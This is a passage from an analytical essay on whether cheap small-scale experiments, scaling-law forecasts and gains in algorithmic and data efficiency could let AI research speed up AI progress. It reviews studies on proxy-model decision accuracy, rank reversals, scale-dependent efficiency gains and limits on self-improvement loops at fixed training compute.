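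The result is hard to apply to frontier language models for two reasons. First, Wesanekar and colleagues chose how to shrink their models using past changes whose full-size results Meta already knew. A company that makes a much larger run each time has few such results, and none at the size it is about to train. Second, the savings are modest by the standards of language-model research. The low estimate for GPT-4.5's final run was 86 million chip-hours, and testing one idea with 12% of that would cost about $20 million. Small ladders are far cheaper, but the study does not show that rankings stay the same when compute is cut a thousandfold.

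### From loss to benchmark scores

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave its abilities uncertain. Magic trained two models with the same method, one with ten times the compute of the other. The larger model's loss on written solutions to math problems was only 9% lower. But after a short round of reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 72% of a set of competition problems and the smaller one solved 31%.

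OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of a coding benchmark, but performance on many benchmarks is harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A small model may fail every problem in a hard benchmark, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. Microsoft AI points out that models often can't answer multiple-choice questions until they are surprisingly large, and that scores can depend on trivial details of formatting. For these reasons, it judges changes to pretraining by the resulting models' loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, giving half the weight to code.

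Benchmark scores are also noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on one science test varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 saved versions from a run. When they forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 benchmarks, the forecasts tended to be worse for benchmarks where that model's score fluctuated more near the end of training, with a correlation of 0.65. Averaging the scores of several saved versions improved the forecasts and needs no extra training.

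Loss on ordinary web text can be a poor substitute for benchmark results when comparing models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by this loss and compared the ranking with their results on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. They did much better by giving each model solutions written by stronger models and measuring how well it predicted each token, with some tokens counting more than others. A combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that had not been used to choose it. The test takes little compute because the model only reads the solutions and doesn't write its own.

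Loss may still be useful for choosing ideas, since the 18 models in these results came from six families with different training data and post-training. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, even when their designs differ. If so, loss is a good way to compare two architectures trained on the same data, but using it to compare two datasets is riskier. Developers could instead post-train a model pretrained on each dataset and test the result, but Microsoft AI considers a full post-training run for every data mix too expensive.

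### When the large run differs from the small ones

A scaling law describes how one method performs at several sizes. If the data or the optimization changes between the small runs and the large one, the curve can change too, and researchers can't detect this from a good fit to the small runs.

Some differences between small and large runs are hard to avoid because good data are scarce. Microsoft AI had about 300 billion tokens of high-quality math text, and its final run went through them 5.3 times on average. At 100 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model in its ladder would train on only about 2 billion tokens of math, without repeating any. A dataset could then look better in the small run than it would after five repetitions. To prevent this, Microsoft AI also shrinks the datasets in its small runs. In this example, it would keep about 0.4 billion tokens of math and repeat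 them about five times.

The amount of training data per parameter also differs between test runs and the final run. Microsoft AI tests most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, but its final run used about 865, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterward. Testing at the higher ratio would remove this difference, but each small run would need at least four times as much compute.

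### Reinforcement learning

Forecasting is less developed for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fit an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, then trained for another 50,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. Across three runs of the same method, the ceiling varied by about ±0.02. The method can therefore detect a large improvement, such as a fix to numerical precision that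 raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but not a small one.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta reports gains of this kind for Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the laws fit almost equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The model trained on math alone stayed closer to the simpler law, while the one trained on math and code began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. Predictions for math tests held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. A company deciding whether to pay for a longer run needs to know which law applies, but in this case it would have had to pay for more of the run to find out.

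Other work from 2026 is starting to add evidence. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Tan and colleagues of how model size, data and compute jointly affect reinforcement learning in math, and another by Shen and colleagues of how the returns from reinforcement learning relate to pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests scaling laws on agents that play a game, including one trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP. It notes that few such studies exist and that earlier researchers found scores hard to predict because the scores did not rise smoothly.

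These forecasts also save less money than the ones for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, mostly predicted the later part of a run from the earlier part. If a company has to complete half of a run to predict the rest, it saves at most half the cost of testing an idea, compared with more than 99% for a small pretraining ladder. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 chip-hours for each of their main comparisons, or about $32,000 at $2 an hour, though the newer chips they used probably cost more per hour.

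The largest runs are already far beyond the range of these tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours if every chip ran throughout. That is 70 times as many chip-hours as the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Reflection AI saw "no sign of a plateau", but an S-shaped curve also looks like steady progress until it approaches its ceiling.

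## How often small experiments pick the right idea

Researchers often train one small model per idea and take the best performers further, instead of fitting a scaling law for every idea. These small, cheap runs are called proxy experiments. Since 2025, several teams have also trained the larger models to measure how often proxy experiments pick the right idea.

### What a cheap screen saves

An invented example shows how much the accuracy of small experiments matters. A company has 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good. A full test of an idea costs 1 unit, and a small proxy experiment costs 0.001. 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass the proxy experiment, and the company runs a full test of every idea that passes.

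Screening all 1,000 ideas costs 1 unit. On average, 8 good ideas pass, along with 49.5 of the 990 bad ones, so the full tests cost 57.5 units. The company spends 58.5 units in total, or about 7.3 per good idea found. Fully testing every idea would find all 10 good ones but cost 1,000 units, or 100 per good idea.

About 85% of the 58.5 units goes on full tests of bad ideas. Making the proxy free would save only 1 unit, but halving the share of bad ideas that pass it would cut the cost per good idea found to 4.2 units. A cheap second filter to catch false positives before the full test would help for the same reason. If only one idea in 1,000 is good, each good idea found costs about 65 units, because the company runs full tests on about as many bad ideas but finds a tenth as many good ones.

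### Decision accuracy

The largest public test of proxy experiments is about training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared 25 corpora that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours to train on H100 chips, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

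DataDecide tested how well small models predict which of 25 corpora produce the best 1-billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Its measure, decision accuracy, is the share of corpus pairs in which the same corpus gives better results at both the small and the large size. There are 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% right, using about 2% of the compute of the large models. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

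Some of the errors were probably unavoidable. When large models were trained on the same corpus with different seeds, their scores on a benchmark could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues averaged three runs to decide each winner, but chance could still have decided between two corpora with close scores.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and extrapolating. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. This is surprising because a scaling law can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't do. The corpora's trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

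A proxy with 80% accuracy would save much less than the hypothetical one above. For a rough conversion, suppose the proxy scores of good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of equal width, and the company sets its threshold so that 80% of good ideas pass. The other numbers stay the same.

| How often a good idea outscores a bad one | Bad ideas that pass | Total cost | Cost per good idea |
|---|---|---|---|
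| 80% | 36% | 369 | 46 |
| 85% | 27% | 273 | 34 |
| 90% | 17% | 173 | 22 |
| 96% | 5% | 58.5 | 7.3 |

At 80%, more than a third of the bad ideas pass, and the screen cuts the cost per find by only about half. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the pairs that small models get wrong are likely to be near-ties, where the mistake matters little, while a really good idea should stand out from a bad one. None of the studies directly measures pass rates for good and bad ideas.

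### Scoring small models

Much of the improvement since then has come from scoring the small models differently. Even when a small model fails almost every question on a hard benchmark, researchers can measure how much probability it gives to the correct answers. Using these scores, Magnusson and colleagues correctly predicted more than 80% of decisions on several benchmarks, including two coding tests, with 0.01% of the large models' compute. On two math tests, their predictions stayed close to chance.

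Heineman and colleagues used the same corpora to work out why some benchmarks are more useful than others. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in a model's score near the end of training, each divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, though neither measure predicted it well alone. Leaving out noisy questions can therefore improve decision accuracy. Using only 16 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, raised it by 2.6 percentage points over the full test.

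Scoring models by bits per byte instead of accuracy produced a larger gain. Bits per byte is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length. When models with 150 million parameters were used to rank the large ones, this change raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% for the average score on 30 benchmarks, and from 51% to 90% for one set of math problems.

The 90% decision accuracy on math is less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues use the same score for small and large models, so the figure means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. It doesn't measure how well small models predict which large model will solve more problems, which is what a company wants to know. Magnusson and colleagues had also got above 80% on math by changing the metric for the large models, but they left open whether that was justified.

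Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on more data, its accuracy on a set of 500 math problems fluctuated and drifted downward, while larger models improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, has a frontier model write out its reasoning for each problem and measures how well the small model predicts each token of that reasoning. It gives more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident in, which reduces the influence of formatting and style.

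On the 25 corpora, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with models of fewer than 100 million parameters. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than other scores to reach the same accuracy. One of its most efficient proxies had 3.7 million parameters and trained on 87 million tokens. Training it takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two seconds on an H100 at peak speed.

But this ranking test used only two fairly easy benchmarks, one on science and one on common sense, because harder reasoning tests were too noisy even for the large models. Koh and colleagues did use harder math and coding tests with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters, but they compared different amounts of training on a single dataset, so the results show whether a small model can predict the benefit of further training. They also trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on one more dataset to see whether the method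 carried over. These results are weak evidence that small models can be used to choose the best data for reasoning.

Patel and colleagues further reduced the compute needed to rank the 25 corpora. Their best measure was the share of tokens in a stronger model's solution that were among the small model's five most likely guesses, with common tokens counting for more. It reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same decision accuracy.

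Some of that lead may be luck, because Patel and colleagues picked the score from a library of 80 after seeing how each did on these corpora. A score that works in one setting can fail in another. When they used rBridge to rank their 18 reasoning models, its average correlation with the models' results was only 0.33. They also note that nobody has shown that their scores can be used to choose pretraining data for hard reasoning tasks.

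All four studies base their rankings on the same 25 corpora, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. A score developed on these corpora may do worse on new ones.

### Learning rates that change the winner

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a more independent test in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, with 23 data recipes of their own and more than 20,000 training runs. They object that *DataDecide* trained models on every corpus with the same settings. A company would tune its large model's settings to the data it had chosen, so datasets should be compared using the best settings for each. They therefore tuned each large model separately for each recipe. Their models came from three families and ranged from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

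With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. In one comparison, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. When Wang and colleagues made the learning rate much smaller, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%.

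The improvement matters because a company usually tests only the top few recipes at full size. With standard learning rates in the small runs, the best recipe on that shortlist could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than that of the best recipe overall.

The explanation starts with one step of training. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the test text by about:

Δloss ≈ −aη + cη²

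Here a measures how well the direction of the step, which depends on the training data, matches the direction that would improve the test loss. The second term comes from the curvature of the loss, which can make a long step overshoot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset A has a = 10 and c = 30, while dataset B has a = 8 and c = 10. At η = 0.05, A reduces the loss more than B (0.425 versus 0.375), but at η = 0.2, B reduces it more than A (1.2 versus 0.8).

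At a very small learning rate, the squared term almost disappears and the ranking depends only on *a*. Wang and colleagues found that this ranking stays nearly the same as models grow and agrees well with the ranking after full tuning. They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, which are simple networks that are easier to analyze.

Training with a smaller learning rate takes no extra compute. The recommended rate is 10 to 100 times lower than the standard one. But a model that trains this slowly learns little, so the method would probably not help in testing a new optimizer or learning-rate schedule, whose whole benefit is faster learning. The experiments also cover only training that goes through the data once.

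### Rank reversals with repeated data

Microsoft AI shrinks the datasets in its small runs so that those runs repeat scarce text as often as the final run will. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that this method corrected failed predictions of the best data mix across several model sizes and datasets.

Matching doesn't help the company choose the number of repetitions. Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied this choice in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, using models of 35 to 520 million parameters. Each model trained on a mixture of 80% specialized text and 20% general web text. The specialized text came from a pool of 100 million tokens, so repeating it more also meant a longer run and more web text.

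They found clear cases of rank reversal, in which the better of two options at small scale is the worse at large scale. On a collection of formal mathematics and code, 16 repetitions beat 8 by 0.007 nats in models with 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 by 0.104 nats at 80 million. In two separate experiments at 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions won by about 0.5 nats and did better with all 12 seeds, even though those models trained on half as many tokens.

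Repeating the data as many times as was best for the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the largest models' loss by 0.85 nats for medical papers and 2.49 nats for court decisions. In the earlier example, the idea that made training 1.2 times as efficient lowered the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Repeating data too often could therefore raise the loss of a company's model by far more than many successful ideas together would lower it, at least when the specialized pool is this small.

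Repeating a small experiment doesn't show whether the better option will stay better in a larger model. Suppose option B's loss is lower than option A's by m in a small model. A overtakes B in a larger model if its loss falls by over m more than B's does. Extra runs at the small size measure m more precisely, but researchers need models of several sizes to estimate how the gap changes.

Wang and Kanamori trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters with seven numbers of repetitions. They estimated how each choice's disadvantage changed with model size, then kept the three most promising choices for the larger models. For both medical and legal text, this shortlist included the best of the seven at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. They estimate that the method would use 65.6% less compute than testing all seven at 520 million parameters. The reduction is only about threefold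 because the method still requires training three models at full size.

The study used one model family and the same learning rate at every size. Small changes in the learning rate can reverse rankings of datasets, so tuning it for each model might have moved the reversals or made them smaller.

### Architectures and larger models

In these studies, experiments on small models identify the better option far more often than chance, and their errors depend heavily on the score and the training settings. But nearly all of the studies test choices of data in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about new architectures at frontier scale.

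Lourie and colleagues ran a rare test of whether small models can settle an architecture choice. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain normalization layers that keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. Designers can place these layers before or after the main computation in each block, and the field took nearly three years to settle on placing them before. Lourie and colleagues tried to reach the same answer using 1,535 small models, with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters.

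Normalizing first did better at the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested and was easier to tune. When they extrapolated to very large models, normalizing first stayed ahead if both designs shared the same irreducible loss, but normalizing afterward eventually won if each design had its own. They chose normalizing first after weighing the extrapolations together with the other evidence, but they already knew which design the field had settled on, which a company with a new architecture would not know.

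The experiment also used a lot of compute for a small-scale test. One run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, so the whole experiment used about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters. Training each design once at that size, without any tuning, would have used less than half as much. The approach saves compute when the final model is much larger. With the same amount of data per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4,900 times the compute of a 1-billion-parameter one, so the experiment would use only about 0.1% as much compute as that run.

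A few tests have larger targets. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives scores for seven selections of fine-tuning data in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The two models' scores put 17 of the 21 pairs of selections (81%) in the same order. The selection that scored highest in the smaller model came second in the larger one, only 0.02 points behind the winner. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But the developers were predicting the results of one training method, not choosing between several.

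The biggest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the estimate for the frontier model GPT-6 Astra is more than a million times that. König and colleagues point out that small experiments can't show by themselves that their results will hold at a larger scale, so researchers have to run larger ones to check. They also note that researchers can't use small models to study abilities that appear only above a certain size. The studies therefore suggest that very small runs can be informative about billion-parameter models, but they don't suggest that x, the extrapolation factor in Whitfill and Wu's model, will keep rising as frontier models grow.

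### What AI researchers expect from smaller experiments

People who have worked at the leading companies disagree about how much smaller experiments could help. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each person at their company while the supply of compute kept growing as before. Most of the five thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress.

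The interviewers also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the AI copies worked out when a smaller experiment would be enough. The table lists each researcher's answer next to the overall speedup in AI progress that their estimates imply.

| Researcher | Gain from smaller experiments | Speedup of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | More than fixing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times | 3.3 times |
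| 3 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 4 | "Massively speeds things up" | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 15 to 20% | 3 to 10 times |

Five opinions that vary this much can't settle the question. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies and before any of the studies above.

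The reasons they gave are more useful than the numbers. They said companies already run many small experiments, and the time needed to write the code usually limits how many. Since AI has removed much of that work, a company can screen many more ideas. One researcher warned that screening more ideas would have limited value if the results didn't carry over to larger models. For example, the researcher said, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

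A company could easily overlook the loss of such ideas, because screening would still save it a lot of money. Suppose that 4 of the 10 good ideas in the invented example work only in large models, so they pass the proxy no more often than bad ideas do. The screen then finds 5 good ideas instead of 8, and the cost of each rises from 7.3 units to about 11, which is still far less than the 100 units that full tests alone would cost. But repeating the same small experiments would not recover the ideas that work only at scale, however many AI researchers the company had to run them.

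## Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Ideas that help only in large models may account for most of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency. If so, a self-improvement loop on a fixed number of chips faces a cost limit that better experiments can't remove, because even a thoroughly tested algorithm would produce its full gains only in a larger training run.

### Measuring progress as a remainder

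Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate it from the growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain, much as economists attribute to technology the growth that labor and capital don't explain. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If new models used 4 times as much compute as old ones, but perform as well as the old methods would have with 12 times as much, A has tripled.

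*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year and 22,000-fold over the period. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, measures capability by benchmark scores instead of loss. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that matched earlier ones with the least compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold a year for the whole training process.

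| Estimate | Covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3–3.5× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | All training | 16–60× | 2–200× |

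The ranges are wide because few developers publish their training compute, so the result can depend on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one comparison to a full year gives a 240-million-fold efficiency gain.

The statistical models can also overstate algorithmic progress. The 2024 study assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If they did not, the model may underestimate the benefit of extra data and attribute the difference to algorithms. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that this bias inflates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The compute needed would then halve every six years, not every eight months.

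In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### Taking a modern model apart

If algorithms really became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to identify the innovations responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by undoing one innovation at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

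Most of the innovations produced small efficiency gains. Normalizing before the main computation in each block instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, a better optimizer by 1.67, a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. If the effects of four of the changes had multiplied, their combined gain would have been 3.55x, but a model without any of the four needed only 1.33 times as much compute. A company that finds thirteen ideas worth 1.2x each may therefore gain much less than the tenfold improvement it would get if they multiplied.

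At this small scale, the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modeling before the transformer. They could not easily test some other innovations, so they took estimates from the literature: about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

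### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, with C now standing for training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in its compute. On the fitted curves, the advantage is about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 90x at 10¹⁸.

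A transformer in the style of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes to the design hardly made the curve steeper. The other innovation whose value grew with scale was the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a training budget in 2023, the gains are:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction;
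- 2.6x from everything else.

These gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 10 of the 12 doublings in that total. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the paper's rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The small-scale rate matches a 76-fold gain over eleven years, while the frontier rate is somewhat higher than the paper's current figure.

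The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM curve has to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Even if the curve is made to pass through a measured point, reducing the gap between the exponents by 25% lowers the total from 3,360x to 485x, and increasing it by 25% raises the total to 35,860x. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at scale than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

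On the other hand, the paper may understate how much depends on scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute. So the evidence that some important gains grow with scale is fairly good, but the 3,360x figure is rough.

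Efficiency gains that grow with scale make the usual measure of progress misleading. Suppose a company adopts the transformer once and afterward only makes its training runs larger. At the historical pace of scaling, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to improve by about 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays the same.

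### A loop with fixed training compute

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem for recursive self-improvement with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

As before, C is capability. Better algorithms raise it only until A reaches T. The table gives C for two amounts of training compute, in arbitrary units.

| Algorithms | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 5 | 50 | 100 |
| A = 10 | 100 | 200 |
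| A = 20 | 100 | 400 |
| A = 1,000 | 100 | 400 |

With T fixed at 10, AI researchers who raise A from 5 to 10 double the capability of the next model. If they then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 100, so the next model is no better at research than the last and the core feedback loop stops. Cheap or plentiful experiments would not help, because what is scarce is compute for the final run. Doubling T at that point quadruples capability, so new chips become more valuable once new ideas stop helping.

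The model also shows how the usual estimates can go wrong. Suppose A stays at 1,000 while T grows from 10 to 20 and C grows from 100 to 400. Someone who assumes C = A × T would calculate A as 100/10 = 10 at first and 400/20 = 20 later, and would wrongly report that algorithms had become twice as efficient.

The actual limit is less extreme. The transformer already beat the LSTM at the smallest scales in the experiments, and Epoch AI notes that models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. But a milder limit could still weaken the loop a lot. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the loop's strength in the earlier calibration falls from 0.56 to about 0.2, further below the threshold of 1. The 1.5-fold rate comes from tiny models, so it is probably too pessimistic for a company whose training runs stopped growing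 at today's frontier. The tenfold rate, which would put the loop above the threshold, is too optimistic if much of it came from scaling up.

Given these corrections, Ho concludes in the Epoch AI essay that an explosion through software alone is less likely than it had seemed, though not ruled out. Ho estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

An algorithm that needs a large training run to be useful may still be cheap to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used in the papers behind 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which would cost less than $100 on a modern chip at 25% utilization. About half of the innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped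 at the amount used to train GPT-2.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and they give a minor innovation the same weight as the transformer. But a University of Chicago team that studied the largest advances found that they needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, as one of its members writes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The Chinchilla correction is an example, because the mistake it fixed mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs.

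### Whether research follows the available compute

The history of efficiency gains may reflect which gains researchers were looking for more than which gains exist. Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies whose compute keeps growing have little reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs, but might find some if their compute stopped growing. Barnett similarly expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to innovations that need less compute.

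This is a good reason not to treat the 1.5-fold rate as a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that many algorithms for small runs remain undiscovered. Academic researchers have had small budgets all along, and the 76-fold gain includes those of their discoveries that others adopted. However, a company could run far more AI agents than there are academic researchers, and many of those researchers probably hoped their methods would scale.

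Forethought adds that a change in scale could help a self-improvement loop as well as hurt it. If each level of compute opens up a new set of useful algorithms, a loop that starts after a few more years of scaling might find many algorithms that nobody could have used before. Past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to progress on fixed chips at 10²⁷ FLOP.

The two readings predict different outcomes for a company whose compute stops growing. If good algorithms are rarer at a fixed scale, its progress should slow and stay slow even if it adds a lot of AI labor. If researchers have not been looking for such algorithms, progress should recover once they do, and the new methods should help small runs at least as much as large ones.

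A company could test this by fixing a limit on the size of training runs for some research teams and raising the limit over time for others. It would then train every new method at several sizes and compare the slopes of the scaling curves as well as the gains at one size. The fixed-limit teams would need enough time to use up the easy ideas, since a quick early gain is consistent with both explanations. The company could also check whether existing methods from developers with little compute lose their advantage as models grow. Epoch AI calls for related work, including larger versions of the LSTM experiments and studies of what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute.

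### Progress in data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger datasets that target the skills people test. Millidge relied mostly on experience, and proposed checking the claim by training old and new methods on old and new data with the same compute.

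Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is again less than the product of the separate gains.

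This supports Millidge for small models, but the balance may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and benefit most from careful filtering, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also point out that many improvements in methods mattered because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure.

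If Millidge is right, training compute limits progress less, because better data can improve a model without a larger run. The cost shifts to obtaining the data and depends on their source. Filtering existing text is the cheapest option. AI agents could test many filters on small models, although rank reversals make such tests unreliable. The supply of text is also finite, and each round of filtering leaves less to gain.

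New data from human experts cost much more. Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, at around $1 billion each. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments. A loop that needs ever more expert labor is not self-sustaining, so AI would have to take over this work too. Cunningham and colleagues think post-training data may be easier to expand and automate than the filtering of pretraining text.

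Training on data written by other models means paying for inference compute instead of experts. It can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Imitation makes it cheaper to catch up with the best existing model, but is much less useful to a company that already has the best model and wants a better one from the same chips.

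## Interpretability tools as a cheaper test of ideas

A small training run shows whether a change lowered the loss, but not why. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. If they could see what a change did inside the model, they might be able to tell a real improvement from a lucky run, or spot one that would disappear in a larger model. Bad ideas could then be rejected before anyone pays for large runs. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI safer, and using their methods to save compute is still largely hypothetical.

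### Who has argued for it

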